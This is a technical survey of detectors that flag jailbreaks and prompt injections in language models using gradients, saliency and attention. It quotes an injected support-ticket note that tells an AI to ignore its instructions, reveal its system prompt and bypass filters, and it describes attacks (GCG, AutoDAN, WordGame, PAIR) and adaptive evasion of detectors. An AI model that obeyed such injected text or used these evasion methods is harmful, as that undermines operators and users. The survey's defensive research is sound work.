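# Predicting jailbreaks and harmful completions from attribution and saliency signals

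## What is predicted, and from which signals

Large language models generate text one small piece at a time, based on all the text before it. Developers train them to refuse some requests and to take instructions from the user, not from documents the user provides. Both kinds of training fail fairly often. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model help with something its safety training would have it refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, web page or tool result, and meant to replace the user's task.

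Operators therefore add detectors. Some use only the text, while others use measurements taken inside the model as it processes the prompt. Many of these measurements are *attributions*, numbers that represent how much each part of the input or model contributed to an output. A small classifier turns these numbers into a prediction. What it predicts depends on the labels in its training data, which vary enough that "detection" can refer to different kinds of prediction.

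### One prompt, several labels

A detector may have to predict that a request is harmful, that the input contains an attack, that the attack succeeded, that the response contains a *hallucination* (a statement that neither the source material nor the facts support), or that something breaks the operator's policy. One of these can easily be true when another is not. For example, a direct request for malware is harmful but contains no jailbreak, while a harmless question about cooking can be pasted into a famous jailbreak template.

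Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, give a good example. The user asks for a summary of a support ticket. The ticket contains an email address, a phone number, a date and a note to the "AI processor", which tells it to ignore its earlier instructions, reveal its hidden system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and explain how to get past the content filters. Suppose the operator's policy forbids revealing the system prompt. The labels for four possible responses would be:

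| Response | Harmful request from the user | Injection present | Attack succeeded | Hallucination | Policy violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Summary with a wrong phone number | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| The real system prompt | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| An invented system prompt | no | yes | arguably | yes | arguably |

The first two labels describe the input and are the same in every row. The others depend on the response, so a detector that runs before the model answers can only estimate them. If the model picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

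Injection attacks often fail. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 against each of two open models, and 800 succeeded on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 569 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Another language model judged each response twice, with a further pass to settle disagreements. An attack counted as successful only if the response visibly and materially complied with the injected instruction, so quoting the injection, translating it or warning about it did not count. A detector that perfectly identified the presence of an injection would flag all 2,000 attacks, including those that failed. That suits an operator who wants to quarantine suspicious documents, but it is much less useful to one who wants to know which sessions an attacker has taken over. Whether the label is an attack's presence or its success also affects which signal looks best, since some signals rank successful attacks well and failed ones poorly.

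A model can also identify an attack without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on the smaller Qwen3-8B, covering 634 turns that contained an injection and that a detector had flagged. In 47% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk but still took a non-defensive action.

The usual mistake in labeling jailbreaks is to count every response that isn't a refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that automated evaluations built this way significantly overstate how well jailbreaks work compared with human judges, partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict non-refusal rather than usable harmful help.

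### Tokens, layers, attention and gradients

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The embeddings pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates every token's list using the tokens before it. The lists between layers are called *hidden activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

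The mixing between tokens happens in *attention heads*, units inside a layer that decide how much each token draws on each earlier one. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and, for each token i that it can draw on, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The *attention weights* are

λᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum Σ λᵢvᵢ. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers with 32 such heads each, and so 512 attention weights for every pair of tokens. Anyone who speaks of "the" attention on a word has already averaged or selected.

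A *gradient* measures how fast the output, such as the probability of a particular next token, would change if a number in the input changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every number in every embedding, but it takes considerable time and memory.

Attribution methods turn these quantities into one score per token. Let X be the prompt, xᵢ the embedding of token i, and p(X) the probability the model gives to the output of interest. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, write out the four standard methods for language models. Gradient saliency adds up the absolute values of the gradient:

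S(i) = ‖∂p(X)/∂xᵢ‖₁

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, which gives the score a sign:

S(i) = xᵢ · ∂p(X)/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a neutral baseline input X′, often all zeros, and collects the gradient along the straight line from there to X:

S(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂p(X′ + α(X − X′))/∂xᵢ dα

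Attribution by removal deletes the token and records the drop:

S(i) = p(X) − p(X without i)

In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. Removal takes a new run for each piece removed. Instead of deleting the token, Ye and colleagues blocked attention to it in every layer so that the remaining tokens kept their positions.

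Integrated gradients uses an integral to deal with saturation, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. If the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 2, the gradient at the input is 0, so gradient saliency and gradient times input both give x no credit, although x is the only variable that could have changed the output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from baseline to input. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. This equals f(2) − f(0) because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Removal, if it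 means resetting x to 0, also gives 1. A language model that already assigns 99.9% probability to its next token is in a similar flat region, where small changes to the prompt hardly affect the probability.

Once there are two variables, the methods can disagree, and no calculation settles which is right. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could be added, gives each ½. Removal gives each 1, since resetting either variable brings the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring its answer to Shapley's is "somewhat subjective".

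### From a signal to an alarm

Nearly all the detectors follow one procedure. The builder extracts a signal (attributions, attention weights, activations), reduces it to a fixed number of features, fits a classifier that converts them into a single score, and sets a score threshold for raising an alarm. The reduction step matters more for text than for images, because prompts vary in length and longer prompts produce larger raw signals.

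Suppose a detector scores four attacks at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and six harmless prompts at 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.50, it flags three of the four attacks (a *true-positive rate*, or TPR, of 75%) and one of the six harmless prompts (a *false-positive rate*, or FPR, of about 17%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to 0 and the TPR to 50%.

The *AUROC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless input. The four attacks and six harmless prompts here form 24 pairs. The two highest-scoring attacks score above all six harmless prompts, the third above five and the fourth above four, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

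A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold an operator can accept, as one of the earliest attribution-based detectors shows. Attribution-based detection came from work on adversarial images, which have tiny pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel them. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) masked each pixel in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. These drops were more spread out in adversarial images than in natural ones, so their first detector was a threshold on the interquartile range of the drops (the 75th percentile minus the 25th). Because it did poorly when the classifier was confidently wrong, they measured the same spread for neurons in the middle layers and combined the results with logistic regression, a weighted sum converted to a probability.

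The improved detector reached an AUROC of 0.958 against a standard attack on one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. It caught 7% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1% and 88% at a rate of 10%. Whether a 10% false positive rate is tolerable depends mostly on how rare attacks are.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a classifier to find the pattern. They computed approximate Shapley values for the 64 neurons of an image network's last hidden layer, one per neuron for each of ten classes, and fed the resulting 640 numbers to a small neural network. It detected adversarial inputs with an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10, and 0.965 on kinds of attack left out of its training. They acknowledged that they did not test attacks designed with the detector in mind.

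Two competing methods need no attribution. An *activation probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's hidden activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), for instance, reports strong and consistent signs of jailbreak prompts in the internal representations of several model families. An *output filter* is a separate classifier or model that checks whether the response text is harmful.

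### Do attention and saliency explain anything?

An attribution is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model relied on. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether attention weights are faithful.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, an older kind of network, with a single attention layer. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means full agreement. The correlation between attention and the effect of removing each word was about 0.3. They also constructed alternative attention weights. For one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the constructed ones on "was",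 yet the prediction stayed the same. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, edited the attention weights of trained classifiers and reached the somewhat milder conclusion that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights one review at a time, separately from the parts of the network that compute them, and so had not shown that any trained model would behave this way. Attention also made little difference on some of the datasets. On one set of news articles, forcing uniform weights lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

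For anyone building a detector, the most useful test in "Attention is not not Explanation" put the original network's learned attention weights into a much simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.863 using uniform weights and 0.700 using adversarial weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. The learned weights therefore carried information that another model could use, although the adversarial weights did just as well on a medical dataset about anaemia. "Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that attention offers one possible explanation of a prediction, not the only one.

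*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the use of attention for this purpose when saliency methods exist, but saliency methods have problems too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of intervening on the input, and the intervention must be valid, meaning that the model saw inputs of that kind in training. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, while people want to know the effect of whole words, as in the saturation example. Removal fails the second because a prompt with words missing is unlike the text the model learned from.

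Ye and colleagues tested attribution methods on recent language models and found none that worked reliably across tasks. They gave models lists of worked examples in which exactly one example settled which rule applied, and checked whether each method identified it. Removal did best overall, but it still missed decisive examples because models often defaulted to a rule that happened to be right, so deleting the decisive example changed nothing. Plain gradient saliency often beat integrated gradients, although theory favours integrated gradients, and gradient methods tended to get worse as models grew.

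In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) blanked out words at random, using each word's attribution score to set its chance of being kept. The attribution methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained.

Findings on attention in modern models appear to conflict because studies treat the attention heads differently. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to words such as "of" and "the" by 16–24% in every head at once, and saw no effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are small, and they confirmed the increase only at short distances. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to say a certain word. Where most of the failures occurred, the share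 of attention on the forbidden word, averaged over heads, was 0.011 when the model said the word and 0.012 when it obeyed.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learned a separate coefficient for each attention head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals per example. The weighted sum of the heads' attention then predicted the effect of removing text from new prompts about as well as actually carrying out many removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which the plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. It seems likely that particular heads carry much of the useful information and that averaging obscures it.

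A classifier only needs a signal that is distributed differently in attacks and harmless prompts, even if that signal doesn't explain the model's behavior. For example, a model might compute the decision to obey an injected instruction outside its attention heads, while a few heads shift attention toward the injected text as a side effect. Editing those heads would not change the decision, and a heat map drawn from them would misrepresent how the model reached it, but a detector that reads them would still work. Conversely, an attribution can be faithful but useless as a feature if the last word of the prompt really does account for most of the output in both attacks and harmless prompts.

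Faithfulness matters when someone acts on the attribution itself, for example by deleting the passage it flags. If it flags the wrong passage, the injection stays in and the document loses a harmless paragraph. Faithfulness also matters on new data, where a coincidental correlation may not hold. Gupta and Tembey point to a case in which the length, position and surface appearance of the injections could explain a probe's high score.

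Whether a signal is only a side effect of the attack also matters against an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows of the detector and shapes prompts to avoid it, because such an attacker may be able to suppress a side effect while keeping the attack. Gupta and Tembey explain that attention ranks successful attacks so well because a model has to use information from the injected text in order to follow it. They did not test whether this also makes attention hard to evade, since their attackers never saw the detectors' scores. The need to use the injected text does not determine which heads must draw on it, or how strongly, and Jain and Wallace's rearranged weights are a further reason not to assume that attention is hard to evade.

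## Scoring a prompt by its gradients

A backward pass can produce gradients for the prompt's tokens or for the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers set during training and kept fixed while the model answers. Only gradients for the tokens are saliency. GradSafe, which most later gradient-based detectors build on or use as a baseline, uses gradients for the parameters. It gives the prompt a score but can't show which words caused it, because no number in its gradient corresponds to a particular token.

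### GradSafe, step by step

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, pair every prompt with the reply "Sure", whatever the model would really have answered, and compute the loss

L = −log p("Sure" | prompt)

The loss L is small if the model was already likely to begin its response with "Sure". GradSafe then computes the gradient ∂L/∂W for every weight matrix W. In training, a small step against this gradient would make the model more likely to answer the prompt with "Sure". GradSafe uses the gradient only to characterize the prompt and never updates the weights.

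The fingerprint of Llama-2-7B, the model they used, has about 7 billion numbers. They cut each gradient matrix into its rows and its columns, which gives 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, and looked for the slices that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. This takes four reference prompts. The unsafe ones request fake news about China and, inside a jailbreak template, a pornographic story. The safe ones request a cake recipe and a story about pets. The selection runs once:

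1. In each slice, average the gradients of the two unsafe prompts. This average is the unsafe reference.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each of the four prompts and the reference. Cosine similarity is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
3. Subtract the safe prompts' average similarity from the unsafe prompts' average, and keep the slice if the gap exceeds 1.

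A gap above 1 requires the safe prompts' average similarity to be negative, because no similarity can exceed 1. In the surviving slices, their gradients therefore tend to point away from the unsafe reference. The unsafe prompts' similarity is high largely by construction, since the reference is the average of their own gradients. Even if the two unsafe gradients were perpendicular and equally long, each would have a similarity of 0.71 with the reference. About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns passed, roughly 200,000 slices in total.

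To score a new prompt, the detector computes its gradient for "Sure", takes the cosine similarity with the unsafe reference in each surviving slice, and averages the results. Every slice counts equally, however large or small its gradient. Suppose only three slices had survived, with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average would be 0.30, above the published threshold of 0.25, so the detector would flag the prompt. If the last similarity were −0.2 instead, the average would be 0.20 and the detector would not flag it.

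Xie and colleagues suggest that unsafe prompts have similar fingerprints because forcing "Sure" onto them works against the model's safety training, which affects much the same parameters whatever the prompt requests. The form of the loss makes this plausible. At the model's output, the gradient for each possible first token equals that token's probability, minus 1 in the case of "Sure". When the model is about to refuse, most of the probability is on the opening of a refusal, so the gradient corresponds to a shift from refusing to "Sure", whereas for a cake recipe it corresponds to a shift from one helpful opening to another.

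Their experiments fit this account. The method almost stopped working on the version of Llama-2 that had not yet had safety training. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm Sorry" reduced performance only slightly, while replacing it with the uninformative reply "I" reduced it a lot. The account also suggests that the method may work less well on a jailbreak good enough to make the model start with "Sure", since the gradient would then reflect little refusal.

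### What GradSafe achieved in 2024

Xie and colleagues measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the curve of *precision* (the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe) against *recall* (another name for the true-positive rate). Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe prompts in the data, so values from different datasets are not comparable. ToxicChat consists of real user prompts, about 7% of them toxic in the test set. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, written to test whether models refuse too much. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest.

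GradSafe, which uses four examples and no fine-tuning, scored 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest. Llama Guard, a version of the same Llama-2-7B that Meta had fine-tuned on about 10,000 labeled prompts and responses, scored lower on both, at 0.635 and 0.889. GPT-4, told only to label each prompt safe or unsafe, did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest and worse on ToxicChat.

The paper presents GradSafe as a jailbreak detector, but a footnote says it uses "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. These two benchmarks mostly test whether a request is harmful or toxic, not whether it contains a jailbreak. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, tested GradSafe on jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B. Its AUROC was 0.94 on one group of handwritten jailbreaks, but 0.80 on AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts automatically, and 0.79 on Cipher, which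 conducts the conversation in cipher. On Vicuna-7B, a model with the same architecture, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.79 on all the attacks in their main comparison.

Selecting slices helps. When Xie and colleagues skipped the selection and computed a single cosine similarity over the entire gradient, AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633. The choice of unsafe reference prompts also matters. With two drawn at random from a pool of ten, AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042 across draws, so the published pair (0.936) was a fairly good one. Using all ten gave 0.932. Swapping the safe prompts made almost no difference.

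A variant, GradSafe-Adapt, replaces the plain average with logistic regression on the individual similarities. It reached an AUPRC of 0.816 after training on the training half of ToxicChat, about 5,000 prompts. With a fifth of that data, it roughly matched a Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. This version is probably more useful for an operator with some labeled traffic, although it still needs the full backward pass for every prompt.

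None of these averages shows how GradSafe does at a strict false-positive rate, and the original experiments did not include an adaptive attacker.

### Three ways to change the comparison

The direct successors keep the reply "Sure" and the parameter gradients, and change how they compare one fingerprint with another.

GradCoo, which Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, built on the same four reference prompts, ignores the signs of the gradients. Take an unsafe reference of (3, −1) and a new prompt with gradient (−3, 1). Their cosine similarity is −1, as low as it can be, although the same parameters are involved to the same degree. GradCoo divides the gradients within each model component (an attention head, for example) by their standard deviation and takes absolute values. It then computes the dot product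 of the new prompt's gradient with an unsafe reference, sᵤ, and with a safe reference, sₛ. The component's score is

sᵤ / (sᵤ + sₛ)

and the prompt's score is the average over components. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the new prompt above becomes (3, 1). If the safe reference is (1, 3), then sᵤ is 10, sₛ is 6, and the score is 0.625. Note that the safe prompts now take part in the scoring itself, where GradSafe used them only to select slices.

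AUPRC rose to 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest. These gains are modest, and on ToxicChat recall rose from 0.667 to 0.779 while precision fell from 0.753 to 0.714. GradCoo's stability may be a better argument for it than these gains. AUPRC on XSTest stayed between 0.940 and 0.960 across six different affirmative replies, and using different reference prompts changed the results by less than a percentage point. The method worked on 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but added little on Qwen models of 3 billion parameters or fewer.

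Without absolute values, GradCoo's AUPRC on XSTest fell to 0.575, more likely because of the fraction in its score than because of the signs themselves. GradSafe also keeps the signs, and it gets 0.936. With signed products, sᵤ + sₛ can be close to zero or negative, which makes GradCoo's ratio meaningless.

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) relies on labeled data instead of a handful of references. It takes the parameter gradients from only the last five transformer blocks and stacks them into one large matrix. For each neuron, it marks the 200 connections with the largest absolute gradients as 1 and the rest as 0, which discards both sign and size. It then splits the matrix into 16 blocks of columns and replaces the rows in each block with 20 cluster centers. With 4,096 columns, this leaves 81,920 numbers per prompt. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that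 can learn curved boundaries, learns to separate safe from unsafe prompts from these numbers.

On ToxicChat, SafeQuant reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.85, against 0.71 for GradSafe. On XSTest it did worse, with 0.85 against 0.90. The largest difference was on WordGame, a jailbreak that replaces harmful words with innocent ones and has the model infer the originals. SafeQuant scored 0.80 and GradSafe 0.23 on this attack, using Llama-3-8B. GradSafe also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of harmless exam questions in 57 subjects, from 54.1% to 42.6%, presumably because it blocked some of the questions. SafeQuant left accuracy unchanged.

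This comparison favors SafeQuant, which had trained on 80% of the WordGame prompts, while GradSafe had four references that looked nothing like them. GradSafe-Adapt, which also trains on ToxicChat, is a fairer comparison, and its F1 on WordGame was 0.725. Padakandla and colleagues also tried keeping gradients at random positions instead of the largest ones. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate jailbreak prompts, random selection scored 0.84 and the full method 0.85, so most of the advantage over GradSafe (0.45) on that dataset seems to come from having training data.

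Their test of generalization is also narrow. They left one category of harm out of training at a time, such as malware or economic harm, and classified 86–97% of its prompts correctly. But every prompt used the WordGame template, so training and testing covered the same attack family.

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) reuses GradSafe's cosine similarities and adds a second reply, "Sorry". It computes one score for each reply and flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The ten safe and ten unsafe reference prompts come from the GradSafe paper. When the detector flags a prompt, the system writes the first words of a refusal and lets the model continue. This guarantees a safe opening, but the model may still write something unsafe after it.

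In their abstract, they report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe. This holds on XSTest, where false positives fell from 32 to 15, but missed unsafe prompts rose from 10 to 18. On ToxicChat, false positives rose from 79 to 129. (These counts follow from their reported precision and recall.) They also evidently calculated false-positive rates by dividing by all prompts, which gives lower figures than the usual method of dividing by safe prompts only. By the usual method, the rate on XSTest fell from 12.8% to 6.0%, not from 7.1% to 3.3%, and on ToxicChat it rose from 1.7% to 2.7%.

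The table compares F1 scores. All the detectors in it run on Llama-2-7B except Gradient-Controlled Decoding, whose figures are averages over three model families.

| Detector | Labeled examples | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | about 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| GradSafe | 4 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| GradCoo | 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 20 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
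| GradSafe-Adapt | about 5,000 | 0.73 | no training set |
| SafeQuant | about 5,000 (ToxicChat) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With only a few reference prompts, then, two years of refinements gained at most four points of F1 on either benchmark.

### Gradient Cuff and the slope of the refusal rate

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from how often the model refuses, and use no gradient with respect to the parameters. They define the *refusal loss* of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it, and estimate this by sampling N answers and searching them for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot":

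f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

If f is below 0.5, the detector rejects the prompt at once. Otherwise it measures how sharply f changes when the prompt changes slightly. Hu and colleagues had noticed that the refusal loss tends to be steeper for malicious prompts.

A keyword search has no gradient, so they estimate one by trial. They draw a random vector u, add a small multiple μu to the embedding of every token in the prompt, sample N new answers, and record the change in f divided by μ. Repeating this with P random vectors gives the estimate

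g(x) = Σᵢ [f(E + μuᵢ) − f(E)] / μ · uᵢ

where E stands for the prompt's embeddings. The detector flags the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold, which they set on harmless prompts so that the false-positive rate stays under a chosen limit. Because every token receives the same nudge, the result does not attribute anything to individual tokens.

In the main experiments, N and P were both 10 and μ was 0.02. If f drops from 0.9 to 0.6 in one direction, the slope is −0.3/0.02, or −15. Much of this can be noise, because each estimate uses only ten answers. When the true value of f is 0.8, two independent estimates typically differ by about 0.18, which alone gives a slope of about 9. A harmless prompt that the model never refuses has f = 1 every time and a slope of 0. Part of what the second step measures may therefore be whether the model occasionally refuses, which is useful information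 but different from how f changes around the prompt.

With a limit of 5% on false positives, Gradient Cuff flagged 88% of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 74% on Vicuna-7B, averaged over six attack methods. The first step alone caught 70% on Llama and 30% on Vicuna, mostly prompts that the model would have refused anyway. The second step matters more on Vicuna, which refuses less. The detector was also easier to evade on Vicuna. It caught 69% of jailbreaks from PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps rewriting the jailbreak, but only 36% when the attackers adapted PAIR to the detector.

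The method can require N(P + 1) sampled answers per prompt, or 110 with these settings, while GradSafe needs one forward and one backward pass. Hu and colleagues report that when queries were processed in batches, ten times as many took only 1.3 times as long.

### Saliency over the prompt's own tokens

Detectors that classify jailbreaks from per-token saliency appear to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Methods that score each token mostly use the scores to edit the input or to explain a decision made some other way.

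Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, provide the clearest case of editing. They measure how strongly each token affects the probability of the sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", called y here:

Influence(i) = ‖∂ log p(y | X) / ∂xᵢ‖₂

Token Highlighter's influence score is gradient saliency with a different norm and a logarithm. The method selects the quarter of the tokens with the most influence and multiplies their embeddings by 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the model. The model then answers the modified prompt. On Vicuna-7B, this reduced the average success rate of six jailbreak methods from 73% to 14%, compared with 24% under Gradient Cuff. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes both methods in the same notation, with Gradient Cuff as a detector and Token Highlighter as a way to weaken an attack.

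Token Highlighter weakens the most influential quarter of the tokens in every prompt, without deciding whether the prompt is an attack. GCG jailbreaks append an optimized string of near-gibberish to a request, and in the examples that Hu and colleagues show, the highlighted tokens all fell inside that string. In harmless prompts, they were words and marks such as "How", "Please" and "?". A person can see this difference, and IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* lets people inspect prompts this way. But harmful requests without a jailbreak produced the same kind of highlights as harmless ones. Because every prompt has a most influential quarter, a classifier would need some feature that differs between prompts, such as how concentrated the influence is or where in the prompt it falls. Hu and colleagues did not test one.

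The choice of which output to take the gradient of also matters. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) uses saliency to find and mask the parts of an image that carry a prompt injection. If the attack leaves the first predicted token unchanged, the gradient of that token's probability mostly reflects how likely the token is in general and carries very little information about the harmful text that follows. *Localize and Neutralize* therefore takes the gradient of the length of a hidden-activation vector instead. A text classifier built on the saliency of "Sure" could have the same problem when harmless prompts and successful jailbreaks both make "Sure" likely.

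Chen and colleagues, whose tests of GradSafe appear above, use saliency only as an explanation. Their detector uses the probability of the most likely first token, on the theory that jailbreaks make the first token less certain. They put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, divide the model's raw scores by a temperature τ before the softmax, and flag the prompt if the highest probability is below a threshold. The temperature can change which of two prompts has the higher top probability. With τ = 1, the raw scores (10, 9, 1) give a top probability of 0.73 and (10, 8, 8) give 0.79. With τ = 2, the order reverses, with top probabilities of 0.62 and 0.58.

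Most of the improvement over first-token confidence alone comes from the instruction. Against AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B, first-token confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.16, meaning the model was usually *more* confident on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts. Adding the instruction raised the AUROC to 0.79, and adding the temperature as well raised it to 0.80. On Llama-2-7B, the two changes together raised it from 0.87 to 0.96. The detector adds almost nothing to the running time, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. However, an attacker with full access to Vicuna and the detector lowered the AUROC to 0.48.

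To find out why the instruction helps, Chen and colleagues measured its share of the saliency. Let the instruction have m tokens and the prompt q tokens, and let SC(i, n) be the saliency of input token i for the nth generated token. The contribution of the instruction to the first k generated tokens is

PCₖ = (1/k) Σₙ [ Σᵢ₌₁..ₘ SC(i, n) / Σⱼ₌₁..ₘ₊q SC(j, n) ] × √((m + q)/m)

where n runs from 1 to k. The fraction is the instruction's share of all saliency, and the square root compensates for the fact that a short instruction gets a smaller share of a long input. On Vicuna-7B, the instruction contributed more to the first token when the prompt was harmless than when it was a jailbreak. The difference was smaller over the first five or ten tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks draw the model's focus away from the instruction, so its confidence rises less.

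The square root only partly compensates for prompt length, however. Suppose every token has the same saliency and the instruction has 6 tokens. With an 18-token prompt, the instruction's share is 6/24, and multiplying by √(24/6) gives 0.5. With a 594-token prompt, the share is 6/600, and multiplying by √(600/6) gives 0.1. Length alone produces a fivefold difference in the direction that Chen and colleagues observed, so if their jailbreaks were longer than their harmless prompts, some of the finding could be an artifact. They did not use PCₖ as a detection score, and anyone who does would first need to check whether it beats a classifier based only on prompt length.

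## Scoring a prompt by where the model attends

A language model already computes attention weights to produce the first word of its answer, so a detector that uses them needs no backward pass. Most attention-based detectors compare attention on text that the operator trusts, such as an instruction to summarize an email, with attention on text that an outsider may have written, such as the email itself.

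### How attacks move attention

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) added up each head's attention to the instruction from the last token of the prompt, which has the most direct influence on the first token of the answer. In Llama-3-8B, certain heads in the early and middle layers put much less attention on the instruction, and more on the injected text, when the data contained an injection. Hung and colleagues call this the *distraction effect*. Among several standard kinds of injection, those that succeeded more often also left less total attention on the instruction.

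Gupta and Tembey found the same pattern in individual attacks on two 2026 models. Attention Tracker, the detector that Hung and colleagues built on the distraction effect, ranked successful attacks above harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen3.6 and 0.887 on Gemma 4. For failed attacks, the figures were 0.691 and 0.636. The attention shift therefore seems to occur mainly when an injection succeeds.

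To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with versions that add a standard text presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so the detector might partly be recognizing the added text. But they make up only 7% on Qwen, where the gap between successful and failed attacks is just as large, so the added text probably explains little of the gap.

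Jailbreaks have a similar effect. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, split a jailbreak into the harmful request and the text around it that gets the model to comply. They then compared the attention on the request with and without that text:

attention rate = (attention on the request inside the jailbreak) / (attention on the request alone)

If a head puts 0.20 of its attention on a request presented alone and 0.06 on the same request inside a jailbreak, the rate is 0.06/0.20, or 0.3. Hu and colleagues measured this rate for 100 harmful requests as a GCG attack gradually improved the surrounding text. On Gemma2-9B, the median across layers and heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same decline.

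Attention weights add up to 1, so any extra text takes some attention away from the request, which probably explains why the rate starts below 1. This effect doesn't explain the fall to 0.3, because the extra text was equally long at the start and end. Hu and colleagues also masked part of the text around the request in three types of finished jailbreak. The less they masked, the more often the attacks succeeded and the lower the attention rate was.

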